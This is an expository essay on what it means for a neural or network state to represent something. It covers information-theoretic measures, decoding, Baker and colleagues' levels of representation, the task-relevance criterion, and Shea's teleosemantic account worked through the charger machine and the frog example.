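# Task-relevance as a test of what an internal state represents

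## What it means for an internal state to represent something

In neuroscience, computer science and the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, usually something in the system's surroundings. Researchers attribute representations to brains and artificial neural networks because this helps explain behaviour. They might say, for example, that a rat turns left at a junction because one pattern of activity in its brain stands for where it is and another stands for where the food is.

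It is hard to tell what a pattern of activity represents because almost any pattern correlates with many things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, discusses a rat that searches a maze for food. An experimenter recording from the rat's brain might find activity that varies with the rat's location. The same activity would also vary with the texture of the maze walls and many other things, so correlation alone doesn't show which of these it represents.

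Real recordings look much like this. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains neurons called place cells that fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, estimated rats' positions on a linear maze from hippocampal activity with an average error of about 13 centimetres. The same activity also differed according to which well in the middle of the maze currently gave water. Hippocampal activity can also differ with texture. Itskov, Vinnik and Diamond (2011), in *Hippocampal Representation of Touch-Guided Behavior in Rats*, had rats touch a textured plate with their whiskers and then turn left or right for a drink. Two textures signalled the same turn to the same spout, so the rat's destination could not explain a difference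 in firing between them. In the larger version of the experiment, 170 of 679 neurons showed such a difference.

*Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* (O'Keefe and Krupic, 2021) tabulates reports of hippocampal responses to odours, tastes, tones, objects, other animals, rewards and elapsed time. O'Keefe and Krupic argue that nearly all of these responses depend on where the animal is, so the cells signal a feature in a place rather than the feature alone. The texture neurons fit that reading fairly well. The rats did the task on two platforms in the same room, and 147 of the 170 neurons distinguished textures on only one of them. Asking whether a neuron represents location or texture may therefore leave out a third option, that it represents a texture at a particular location.

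Baker and colleagues call a measured pattern of this sort an *internal state*. It could be the firing of a group of neurons or the activations of a layer in a neural network. The term is neutral about whether the pattern represents anything. A *feature* is a property of the environment that can vary, such as location, wall texture or the presence of food. The *content* of an internal state is what it represents, if anything. A *task description* is the analyst's statement of what the system is doing: the outcome sought, the actions available, the conditions and the time span. "Getting through this maze" is one task description for the rat, and "finding food" is another.

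### Correlation in bits

An internal state carries information about a feature when the two are statistically dependent, that is, when knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. Information theory puts a number on this. Write s for the feature and r for the internal state. The entropy of s measures how uncertain an observer is about the feature to begin with:

H(s) = −Σ p(sᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ)

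Here p(sᵢ) is the probability of each value the feature can take, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which that uncertainty drops, on average, when the observer learns the state:

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about s that remains once the observer knows r.

Suppose a rat is equally likely to be in any of a maze's four arms, two on the left and two on the right. Its location has an entropy of two bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. A group of neurons fires whenever the rat is in either left arm and stays silent when it is in either right arm. Knowing whether the neurons are firing narrows the location to two arms, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the neurons carry 2 − 1 = 1 bit about location. Now suppose that both left arms are lined with rough boards and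 both right arms with smooth ones. Texture has an entropy of one bit, and the firing determines it completely. The same neurons therefore carry one bit about location and one bit about texture, so we can't tell from these amounts which of the two the neurons represent.

An experimenter can separate location from texture here by relining the maze so that each side has one rough and one smooth arm. If the neurons still fire on the left, they still carry one bit about location but no information about texture. Pohl, Walker and colleagues recommend designs of this kind in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, and warn that an analysis which leaves out a relevant feature can mistake a representation of one thing for a representation of another. Better design does not remove every extra correlation, though. Itskov and colleagues had already separated texture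 from movement, and they still found the texture signal.

That signal was also weak, as signals in single neurons often are. At its peak it typically carried about 0.17 bits. The choice between two equally likely textures has an entropy of one bit, so 0.17 bits is roughly what a two-valued signal would carry if it were right 74% of the time.

Entropies are difficult to estimate when the state is the joint activity of hundreds of neurons and the experiment lasts an hour. Researchers therefore often fit a *decoder*, a model that predicts the feature from the internal state. They record many pairs of state and feature, fit the model on some of the pairs, and test its predictions on the rest. If those predictions beat chance, the state carries some information about the feature. As Pohl and colleagues explain, the score sets only a lower limit on how much, because the model may have had too little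 data or may be too simple to capture the relationship. The information may therefore be present even when a decoder fails, and a better score for location than for texture doesn't prove that the state carries more information about location.

Researchers who study artificial neural networks call a decoder a probe and use it in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing the internal workings of AI models, cautions that an accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model depends on it.

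### Four aspects of use and usability

Because correlations are so easy to find, most people who talk about representation require something more, usually related to how the internal state is used. Baker and colleagues separate four aspects of representation that people tend to conflate.

*Carrying information* is the statistical dependence just described.

Information is *useful* when it bears on the system's goals. Wall texture generally makes no difference to a rat trying to solve the maze, so a state that carries information about texture is not useful for that task. It could become useful if the rat were looking for a good place to climb out. Usefulness depends on the task, so the same neurons firing in the same way can become useful or stop being useful when the task changes.

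Information is *in a usable format* if later stages of the system could access it. The usual proxy for this is linear decodability, which means that a weighted sum of the neurons' activities is enough to recover the feature. This proxy is used because a single later neuron or layer could plausibly compute such a sum.

Information in an internal state is *used*, in the causal sense meant here, when changing it would change later processing or behaviour in a corresponding way. A state may hold relevant information in a convenient format and still have no effect on what the animal does, because nothing downstream responds to it.

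Useful information can be in an unusable format, as it is in the retina. Knowing whether the thing ahead is a cat or a cup helps with many tasks. The signals leaving the retina must carry this information, since everything the visual system later works out from the image comes through them, and by the data processing inequality, mutual information cannot grow along a causal chain. But the retinal pattern for a cat changes whenever the cat turns, moves closer or steps into shade, and a simple linear decoder cannot recover object identity from it. Several stages later, in the inferotemporal cortex, a linear decoder can. The stages in between have rearranged the information about the object without adding any.

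Conversely, information can be in a usable format but have no use for the task at hand. For example, a linear decoder might easily recover wall texture from the rat's brain activity while the rat solves a maze in which texture makes no difference. Baker and colleagues mention a similar example in an image-recognition network trained only to sort objects into categories. A linear decoder could also recover the objects' pose from the network's middle layers.

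"Usable" always means usable by something. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents for anyone who has the key. Likewise, one could say that a person's retina represents object identity for that person, whose brain can decode it, but not for an eavesdropper with a linear decoder. An analyst who reports that a state "does not represent" some feature may have shown only that the decoder can't extract it.

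### Three levels

Baker and colleagues use the four aspects to sort the ways in which researchers employ the word "representation", and arrive at three levels.

At Level 1, *representations as information*, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A network's hidden layer represents its input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This usage is common in machine learning, where it lets people compare the mathematical properties of internal states without first settling a philosophical argument. However, Level 1 has trouble explaining misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet their internal states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Level 1 also doesn't settle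 which of many things a state represents. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of surface texture, so at this level it represents all of them.

At Level 2, *representations as usable*, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, in a usable format, or both. Most decoding studies belong here, since the choice of what to decode reflects a view about what matters to the animal, and the choice of decoder reflects a view about format. Level 2 also makes sense of how a representation can be wrong. Suppose the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces, responded identically to an electrical outlet whose holes look like a face. At Level 1 it would represent "face or face-like object" and could hardly be wrong.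 At Level 2, once an analyst takes the task to be spotting other people, the response to the outlet is a mistake. But the analyst has to supply the task, and Level 2 provides no way to settle a disagreement about which task is the right one.

Level 2 can also cover states that do not track the present surroundings. Before a rat sets off, its hippocampus often produces rapid sequences of activity that correspond to positions further along the route. Golipour and colleagues found that these sequences shifted when the goal moved. The activity does not match the rat's current location, but it could well be useful for the coming run.

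At Level 3, *representations as used*, the state must have downstream effects, and the best evidence for these comes from intervention. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition in particular. For place cells, Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimulating cells tied to a previously rewarded location produced behaviour suited to that location, though the animal was somewhere else. But knowing that a state has such effects does not automatically reveal its content. Researchers have known for decades that activity in a frog's optic tectum, a visual centre in its midbrain, drives the strike at prey, but they still argue over whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also leaves out states that will be used only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone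 has learned by sound and will understand only after learning the language.

Baker and colleagues treat the levels as tools for different research aims, each good for some questions and poor for others. They reject the view that the other levels are approximations to Level 3, and they do not think a study at Level 3 is stronger than one at Level 2 just because of its level.

Working scientists do not use the word "represent" in one settled way. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, the great majority of whom said that cognition involves representations. But when shown a brain area or a neuron that responded to faces, the neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it *represented* faces, though they were comfortable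 saying that it carried information about them. Lange, Baker and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of the three levels as a poster at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, where they asked visitors at which level they think about representation and at which level they publish. Answers varied widely, and nobody reported publishing at a higher level than they think. The poll was informal and included only a small group of visitors to one poster, so it cannot show how common each view is in the field.

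The task enters at Level 2. One version of Level 2, which has great practical appeal, counts only the information relevant to the system's task and treats the rest of the variation in the state as noise. For the rat in the maze, this would keep location and drop wall texture, as many people would expect. But the texture signal is still in the neurons, and an analyst who describes the rat's task as finding food by any route may have to count it again. If only task-relevant information counts, how does that change what a brain or a network can be said to represent?

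## Deciding whether only task-relevant information counts

A feature is *task-relevant* when knowing it can improve performance on the task as the analyst has described it. Under the task-relevance criterion, an internal state can represent only task-relevant features.

Counting only task-relevant information is optional, and an analyst who counts other information too never has to name a task. Naming one requires a judgement that the recordings don't supply, so the restriction should bring some benefit.

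### Too many contents and no mistakes

The best-known argument that representation requires more than correlation comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to neural networks. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and one evening a horse in poor light sets it off. We would naturally say that the person mistook the horse for a dog. But if the state represents whatever it correlates with, it represents something like "dog, or horse in poor light", so it represented the horse correctly. The same reasoning would turn any error into a correct representation, because whatever wrongly sets off the state becomes one of the things it represents. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it.

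Asking for a stronger correlation doesn't help. Robins and De Brigard (2024) point out in *Introduction to the Topical Collection ‘Locating Representations in the Brain’* that a state that makes one thing probable makes "this thing or some other" at least as probable.

We can calculate this in bits for the hypothetical fusiform face area that responds alike to faces and electrical outlets. (In fact, the 2020 study by Wardle and colleagues, which supplied the pictures Baker and colleagues used, did find differences in this area.) Suppose someone sees a hundred pictures, of which 45 show faces, 5 show outlets and 50 show other things, such as chairs. The area is active for every face and outlet, and silent for the rest. Whether a picture shows a face has an entropy of 0.99 bits. When the area is silent, no uncertainty remains. When it is active, the picture shows a face nine times in ten, which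 leaves 0.47 bits. Each happens half the time, so an average of 0.23 bits remains, and the activity carries 0.99 − 0.23 = 0.76 bits about faces. Whether a picture shows "a face or an outlet" has an entropy of one bit, and the activity removes all of that uncertainty. On information alone, then, the area represents "face or outlet" and has made no mistakes.

Suppose the analyst takes the task to be identifying other people. Knowing that a picture shows a "face or outlet" helps somewhat, since it rules out the chairs, but it leaves open whether the picture shows a face. Once someone knows which pictures show faces, learning which of the others show outlets doesn't help with the task. This gives the analyst a reason to pick "face" as the content and to count the five responses to outlets as errors. But if the task were to find objects that look like faces, as it might be for a photographer who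 collects them, the same five responses would be correct.

The same reasoning helps narrow down what a state represents in other cases. A response to a blue circle could represent its colour, its size or when it appears, and Gamez (2012), in *From baconian to popperian neuroscience*, worries that the tests needed to tell these apart might never end. If the subject's task is to press a button for blue things, colour is the obvious candidate. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, lists the steps between a flower in a garden and a neuron deep in the brain, including patterns of light in the air, activity in the retina and impulses in the optic nerve. The neuron correlates with all of them. Someone who wants to pick the flower needs to know where it is, and once they know that, facts about their optic nerve don't help them pick it.

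The criterion doesn't always narrow the list to one candidate, however. Robins and De Brigard repeat Quine's example that the animals with hearts are also the animals with kidneys. If two features always occur together, knowing one is exactly as useful as knowing the other for any task. An analyst can tolerate this in most experiments, but it means the criterion doesn't fully solve the problem that motivates it.

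Fodor proposed a way to allow for error without naming a task. He argued that horses set off the dog state only because dogs do. If dogs had never set it off, horses wouldn't either, but dogs would still set it off even if nobody ever confused them with horses. The state represents whichever cause does not depend on the other. Likewise, outlets would excite the face area only because faces do. Robins and De Brigard report two standing objections. The dependence breaks down when two features always occur together, and it is hard to say which cause is the privileged one without assuming a standard of correctness. An experimenter with a set of recordings also can't easily find out what a face area would do if faces had never excited it.

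Another possibility is to explain error in terms of format. Suppose that the patterns for faces and outlets differ, but a linear decoder can't fully separate them. Even the best linear decoder will then label some outlets as faces, and Baker and colleagues suggest that one could call these misrepresentations. But they are mistakes only because the analyst fitted the decoder to find faces, a choice that already depends on a view about what matters.

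### What a claim about representation is for

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a state should have one content, or a few, and should be capable of error. One reason for this assumption is that we use contents in explanations.

A neuroscientist could in principle describe a rat entirely in terms of electrical impulses going in and coming out. Cao (2022), in the workshop talk *What are representations for?*, asks why anyone would then need representations. Sometimes representation is what we want to explain, as when someone asks how a brain can think about anything. At other times, researchers cite representations to explain something else, such as how an animal finds its way home. In that role, the notion might connect facts about wiring with facts about behaviour, or it might just be convenient shorthand for complicated sets of physical states. Cao advises asking, in each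 context, what we want the notion for.

Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* (2025) gives the fullest answer. Suppose you find an unfamiliar computer on a beach and want to know how it works. You would probably treat some voltages as 1s and others as 0s, and look for circuits that add numbers or compute logical functions. You would then be using arithmetic as a model of the machine, and saying that a voltage "represents" a 1 would mean that it corresponds to that part of the model. Richmond thinks neuroscientists use the environment as a model of the brain in the same way.

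Suppose a mouse walks three metres east and four metres north, then runs straight home. The route home is five metres, roughly south-west. If the mouse reliably takes such routes, something in its brain must work out the return journey from the outward distances and directions, and the geometry is a first model of that process. A researcher who calls some neurons representations of distance and others representations of direction is saying where in the brain to look for each term in the model. The neurons may also carry information about the texture of the walls, but texture is not part of the geometry and is not needed to explain the trip home.

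This also allows for errors. On Richmond's account, a model of face recognition mainly needs to explain how often people get it right. It should cover the successes and the more revealing failures, but can leave out failures caused by boredom, tiredness or too much coffee. When researchers call a case a misrepresentation, they mark it as a departure from the pattern they set out to explain, though they may still want to study it. For example, people regularly make the mistake of seeing faces in electrical outlets, which may reveal a good deal about how they recognise real ones.

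Baker, Richmond and colleagues call it "a natural decision" to keep to task-relevant features, largely because these features matter both to the behaviour and to its explanation. I think this is an important part of the case, but it supports less than one might think.

Richmond recommends the criterion as a way of building models, and expressly sets aside the question of what a neural representation really is. He reports that a 2022 article by Cao similarly holds that whether a state counts as a representation depends on the explanatory context. An analyst who adopts the criterion on these grounds can say, "To explain how the rat gets through the maze, treat these neurons as representing location." The argument does not support the unqualified claim that the neurons represent location.

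### Stored phrases, analysts' choices and sturdy legs

Counting only task-relevant information could lead an analyst to overlook information that a system stores now and needs later. For example, if the task is to follow today's conversation, a foreign phrase learned only by sound doesn't help, so the analyst would leave it out.

Baker and colleagues think that usefulness handles such cases well, since a state can be useful for a future task. The remedy is to include the time span in the task description. Solving a maze and learning to solve it are different tasks, and an animal that is learning has reason to track the overall layout as well as the next turn. Likewise, the phrase is relevant to learning the language.

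This reply is right, but almost any information might become useful given enough time, so an analyst who can lengthen the task at will can make any feature relevant. The analyst therefore has to set the time span before seeing the results.

A more serious worry is that content now depends on what the analyst assumes. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes the philosopher Frances Egan's version of this worry. Activity in the face area varies with faces, face-like shapes, and two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a scientist picks "face" because readers care about face recognition, and nothing in the brain makes it the correct choice. Baker and colleagues concede part of this, since the criterion can't settle a disagreement about the task.

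Heemskerk replies that the system's own abilities limit the choice. What the system can tell apart and what its later stages can decode don't depend on how a scientist likes to present results. For instance, if the neurons respond differently to two faces that share the same dots and curve, then "two dots above a curved line" leaves out a difference that affects their response.

Richmond replies that scientists can give reasons for preferring one account of the task over another. They can ask which account best fits the rest of the animal's behaviour, which leads to models that agree with other models of the brain, and which requires them to dismiss fewer cases as exceptions. For example, researchers disagree about whether the face area processes only faces or helps with expert discrimination more generally. If the evidence shows that it contributes substantially to other tasks, a model based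 on faces alone won't be good enough, and researchers will have to say that the area represents more than faces.

One can also accept the dependence and deny that it does harm. Hacohen (2022), in *What are neural representations?*, holds that to represent something is to have the function of tracking it, where the function is relative to an explanation, and argues that such representations can still be right or wrong. This seems the best answer for most working purposes. The analyst chooses the task, but not which features would help with it or whether the neurons carry information about them. Two analysts who name different tasks can report different contents without contradicting each other, but problems arise when either says what the neurons represent without naming the task.

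Relevance also isn't enough to show that a system represents something. A robot that crosses rough ground on ordinary legs may need to detect the ground's texture and adjust its steps. Baker and colleagues point out that an engineer could instead give it legs whose shape suits many textures, so that it needs no central processing that represents texture. A robot bolted to the floor may also have no use for information about its own location.

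The simple reply is that the criterion was only meant to rule features out. To represent a feature, a state must also carry information about it, and the robot with the sturdy legs may have no state that carries information about the ground's texture. But suppose that vibrations from the ground affect one of its internal states. The robot then carries information about texture, which sounds relevant to walking. Baker and colleagues still call texture task-relevant here, though no longer useful to represent.

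A careful task description can deal with this more neatly by including the available actions, which depend on the robot's body. For a robot with ordinary legs, information about the ground's texture improves performance because the best step on gravel differs from the best step on concrete. The robot with sturdy legs can use the same step on both, so texture isn't relevant to its walking.

Task-relevance can also leave open which of two features a state represents, when both are relevant. An animal in a maze could use information about its location and its next turn, and Richmond discusses hippocampal activity that correlates with both. If the activity correlates with the next turn only because animals drift to one side before turning, location is the better account of it. The reason for preferring location is then a fact about how the animals move, since both features are relevant to the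 task.

### Other ways to draw the line

The most permissive alternative is to count all information, as machine-learning researchers usually do. Landau and Keren defend this usage as sound engineering vocabulary.

Task-relevance can still serve as a measure of a representation's quality. According to the *information bottleneck principle*, the best representation for a task keeps all the task-relevant information in the input and nothing else. Baker and colleagues note that a layer that falls short of this ideal is a worse representation, but still counts as one in the permissive sense.

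Problems arise when people draw larger conclusions from the permissive sense. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, gave networks the same inputs and checked whether they represented the same pairs as similar. Larger and more capable networks matched more closely, even when they worked with different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues proposed that the networks were converging on a single underlying reality.

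Landau and Keren object that this agreement shows how networks arrange their inputs but not what any state represents. They also cite a 2026 reply by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger networks are more likely to resemble each other by chance. Correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, though some local agreement remained. Landau and Keren suggest that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to examine what the states do in particular tasks. An engineer who only wants to compare two networks doesn't need to examine this.

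One can also define usefulness without tying it to a particular task. Baker and colleagues cite a 2013 review, *Representation Learning*, by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, for the view that a useful representation retains as much information about the input as possible and rearranges it so that it can be used for many tasks. This view suits people who build general-purpose models. Information about pose in an object-recognition network would be wasted if only the current task counted, but here it is useful because somebody may later retrain the network to guide a robot's hand.

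The phrase "many tasks" is the weak point. Baker and colleagues observe that nobody yet has a comprehensive mathematical theory of collections of tasks. Without some limit on which tasks are included, every feature is useful for at least one of them, and format is the only remaining constraint.

Philosophers often judge usefulness differently, by what a representation contributes to knowledge. A state that is useful in this sense must be capable of being true or false, and it is more useful if it is true. It is more useful still if it fits with what the system already knows, which is why a new word in a language you speak is more useful than one in a language you don't.

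This *epistemic* value can differ from practical value. Baker and colleagues imagine an animal with an internal state that means "a predator is nearby". Running from nothing wastes little energy and failing to run from a predator is very harmful, so the animal may do best with an alarm that often goes off when no predator is there. Suppose that running always uses one unit of energy, and that staying put when a predator is there does as much harm as losing a hundred units. The animal should then run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. When the chance is 2%, the alarm will be false 49 times out of 50, but running will still be the right policy.

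If the alarm's content is "a predator is nearby", its false positives are misrepresentations, but they are also part of the best strategy the animal has. They therefore can't be treated as failures at the task, as misrepresentations could be with the outlets. An analyst can use the task to decide what a state is about, but should check separately whether the state is accurate, because good performance doesn't prove accuracy.

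The most demanding alternative is to count only the information that the system uses. Baker and colleagues describe an experiment where a person watches a field of moving dots and judges which way they are drifting overall. Parts of the nervous system carry information about the directions of single dots and clusters. Any of this information could be useful, but perhaps only some of those states affect the judgement. A researcher who wants to know how the person reached the judgement will care only about the states that affect it, and will need interventions to find them.

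This is a better guide than task-relevance to what produced a particular piece of behaviour, but researchers still need to think about tasks. When an intervention doesn't settle what a state represents, as in the frog's case, Baker and colleagues note that researchers fall back on hypotheses about the system's goals.

Different questions call for different notions of representation, so whether to count only task-relevant information depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Analysts who want to explain how a system succeeds or fails at a specific task have good reason to adopt the task-relevance criterion, provided that they state the task in their claim about what the internal state represents.

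| Research question | Notion that serves it | What an analyst would say about the rat in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| How do two systems encode the same inputs? | Information only | The neurons represent location, wall texture and anything else they depend on. |
| How could these states help with a named task, and what would count as an error? | Task-relevance | For getting through the maze, they represent location. |
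| Could these states serve many tasks, including ones nobody has chosen yet? | Task-agnostic usefulness | Texture counts as well, if later stages could recover it. |
| What does the system know, and how accurately? | Epistemic value | What matters is whether the neurons have the location right, even if an error would do the rat no harm. |
| Which states produced this behaviour? | Actual use | They represent location only if changing them would change where the rat goes in the matching way. |

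## Choosing which task the system is performing

An analyst who counts only task-relevant information has to say what the task is, but the same behaviour can usually be described as performing several different tasks. Philosophers typically use the example of a frog striking at its prey.

The usual example is a simplified frog. Its eye contains many nerve cells, each responding to one spot in front of the frog. When a small dark thing moves through that spot, the cell fires and the frog's tongue darts there. The thing is usually a fly, which the frog eats. But a pellet moving on a fine wire also makes the cell fire, and the frog strikes at it.

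There are at least four ways to describe a normal strike. The frog hits a small dark moving thing, catches a fly, gets food and promotes its own survival. All four are true at once, but each gives the cell's firing a different content, so different firings count as mistakes under each. In the table below, the moth is small, dark and good to eat.

| Task description | Content of the firing | Firing at a pellet | Firing at a moth | Firing at a fly when the strike will alert a snake |
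|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit small dark moving things | "small dark moving thing there" | correct | correct | correct |
| Catch flies | "fly there" | error | error | correct |
| Get food | "food there" | error | correct | correct |
| Promote survival | "something there that it would help me survive to strike at" | error | correct | error |

The different contents that could be assigned to the same frog's cell form a series, an observation that Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, credits to the philosopher Karen Neander. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to get food. The series runs from contents close to what triggers the cell to contents close to what benefits the frog.

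Adding up the benefits of striking doesn't help to choose between the two descriptions. Martínez proves this in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* for an imaginary creature that grabs orange round things, most of which are peaches, and the same arithmetic works for the frog. Suppose the frog strikes 100 times and catches 90 flies and 10 pellets. A fly provides ten units of energy, and each strike uses one. If the cell is a fly detector, it fired correctly 90 times, for a gain of nine units each, and incorrectly 10 times, for a loss of one unit each, so the total gain is 800. If it is a detector of small dark moving things, it fired correctly all 100 times. The average gain per correct firing is then only eight units, because the pellets are included, so the total is still 800.

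### Shea's task functions

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives a procedure for finding a system's task from its behaviour and history. His theory is a form of *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what a state represents partly by its function, usually meaning what evolution or learning selected it to do. He applies the theory only to fairly simple internal states, not to beliefs, desires or conscious experience.

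The analyst first looks for a *robust outcome function*, which is an outcome that the system produces in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions that bear on success. In Shea's example, a squirrel raiding a bird feeder crawls along a thin branch in the wind, loses its balance, recovers, gets past a "squirrel-proof" collar and reaches the nuts. Getting the nuts is a robust outcome. The wind, unlike the alignment of the planets, is a relevant condition because it could stop the squirrel.

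The inputs have to differ for the system itself. A mechanism that responds at 20°C will probably respond at 19.5°C too, and Shea counts those as one kind of input. If it also responds to a rise in light, that is a second kind. But the system needn't have several ways of producing the outcome. A plant may scatter its seeds in every direction and still qualify, if various signs of the season affect when it does so. A ball that shakes constantly and so always ends up at the bottom of a crater doesn't qualify, because its surroundings don't affect when or how it shakes.

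The next step is to ask why the system has this disposition. The outcome is a *stabilised function* if its past effects help to explain why the system still produces it, by one of three routes:

- natural selection, when producing the outcome helped the system's ancestors to survive or reproduce;
- learning, when feedback from the outcome shaped the individual's behaviour;
- persistence, when the outcome helped to keep this individual organism alive.

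Natural selection, learning and the bird's own survival all help to stabilise a mountain chickadee's habit of returning to food it has hidden. Its ancestors did better because they could do this, the bird has learned from finding food, and earlier meals have kept it alive. Learning can also stabilise an outcome without the other two. If a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its own brain, the stimulation becomes a stabilised function, even though it does not help the rat survive or breed.

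Shea lists specific routes by which an effect can become a system's task, because a more general formula would include too many effects. A leaking gas hose might keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. The effects of the leak then explain why it continues, but few people would say that leaking is the hose's task. Shea also requires the effect to contribute directly and systematically to explaining why the behaviour continues. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it keeps reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. Because the contribution must also be systematic, a single lucky accident doesn't give the animal a new function.

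All of this concerns the past. Shea rejects definitions based on future benefits because almost any outcome would be beneficial in some circumstances, and because a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain the system's current behavior.

Design offers another way for an outcome to become a task. An engineer could build a robot that reliably finds a power source and then uses the energy to blow itself up. No process of learning or survival would stabilise that outcome, but it is what the robot is for. The full definition is therefore:

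task function = robust outcome function + (stabilised function or design function)

Having a task function doesn't show that a system represents anything. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to reviewers of his book of the same name, Shea (2021) discusses a frog that can still wipe irritants off many parts of its body after an experimenter has destroyed its brain. If a collection of direct reflexes produces the wiping, the frog achieves a robust outcome without representations. For representation, Shea also requires internal states that correlate with relevant features of the world, and processing that uses those correlations to perform the task.

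### A machine that drives to its charger

Shea uses an imaginary machine that moves back and forth along a line to show how the parts fit together. The machine has four internal quantities, or registers. Register r varies with the machine's position, and t holds a target value. The machine subtracts r from t to get the difference δ, which determines a, and a drives the wheels. The machine slows as δ shrinks and stops when δ reaches zero.

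At first t changes at random from one run to the next, so the machine stops in different places. Eventually it happens to stop at a charging point. Recharging fixes t at its current value, and from then on the machine returns to the charger from wherever it starts, even if someone blocks its way for a while or pushes it back. Reaching the charger is now robust, and feedback from recharging explains why the machine does it, so it is a task function. (Shea adds that recharging keeps the machine running. But since his definition reserves the persistence route for organisms, the machine strictly needs the learning route, or a designer.)

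Suppose the charger is 10 metres along the line, the machine is at 2 metres, and a is half of δ, in metres per minute. The last column shows what happens if a fault makes r three units too high.

| Register | What it represents | Working normally | With the fault in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | the machine's position | 2 | 5, an error |
| t | the location of the power source | 10 | 10 |
| δ = t − r | the distance to the power source | 8 | 5, an error |
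| a | the machine's velocity | 4 | 2.5 |

The faulty machine stops at 7 metres, when r reads 10, and fails to recharge. The errors in r and δ explain the failure. The register a is not in error, because the machine does start off at 2.5 metres per minute. It would be in error if the wheels slipped. This fits Shea's view that a theory of content should let correct representation explain success and misrepresentation explain failure.

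The history matters because the wiring alone doesn't determine what counts as failure. An earthquake in a workshop could throw together an identical machine by chance, with t set to 10. If another accident changed t to 6 before the machine had ever recharged, it would begin to stop reliably at 6 metres. It might then be failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one, and nothing about the machine so far would favour either answer. If it had already recharged several times at 10 metres, stopping at 6 would be a failure. Shea concedes that this argument rests on intuition. His deeper reason for combining history with robustness is that together they explain why and how a system produces an outcome.

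Each register correlates with many things, so even after fixing the task, the analyst still has to choose which of them the register represents. Suppose there is a lamp at one end of the workbench and the light dims with distance from it, so that r correlates with brightness as well as position. The correlation with position explains the machine's success directly, while an explanation that uses brightness must add that brightness varies with position. Shea calls the correlations that explain success directly *unmediated explanatory information*, and holds that they determine the register's content.

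He also suggests a fallible test, which is to imagine making each correlation a little tighter and see which change would help the machine most. A closer match between r and position would bring it to the charger more often than a closer match between r and brightness, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

Even here, the register t might represent either the location of a power source or the location of a place worth reaching. The two locations are always the same for this machine, and Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate between them.

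### Applying the procedure to the frog

The frog catches flies at many positions and in varied conditions, so catching them is a robust outcome. It is also stabilised, since frogs are disposed to catch flies today partly because their ancestors caught them. Catching a fly at a particular spot is therefore a task function. The correlation between the cell's firing and flies at that spot explains the frog's success without appeal to any other correlation, so on Shea's account the firing represents something like "fly there".

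Fodor objected that natural selection can't support such a conclusion. If all the small dark things the frog's ancestors caught were flies, selection favoured catching small dark things exactly as much as catching flies. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them has a given effect. The frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was black. In another reply to reviewers, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea compares this to weighing an object. Its volume may go along with its mass, but only its mass tips the scales. He therefore excludes "little black thing" as the content. It could help explain the frog's survival, but only with the added information that most little black things nearby are flies.

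The reply works better for colour than for size. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga counts a mosquito's being small enough among the causes of a dragonfly's success in catching it. The same is presumably true of frogs, which can't swallow prey of any size. Bergman sees the correlation between the frog's cells firing and small dark moving things as part of the explanation too, since ancestral frogs caught flies partly because their cells fired at such things. Shea and Bergman disagree about what needs explaining. Shea takes the strike for granted and asks what made it beneficial, while Bergman also asks how the frog came to strike at the right moment.

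At the other end of the series, Shea excludes "something that promotes fitness". A biologist who asks why catching flies helped frogs survive and reproduce learns nothing from the answer that flies promote survival and reproduction, because it only restates the outcome. The answer "flies are nutritious" does explain why catching them helped.

We can rule out several other candidates for related reasons. The pattern of light on the retina helps explain the frog's success only because such patterns usually come from flies. Normal gravity and the absence of poison were necessary for success, but causal explanations don't ordinarily list every background condition or every problem that didn't occur. "Something worth eating" is too broad, because frogs have other mechanisms for catching other prey, and giving all these mechanisms the same content would hide their differences.

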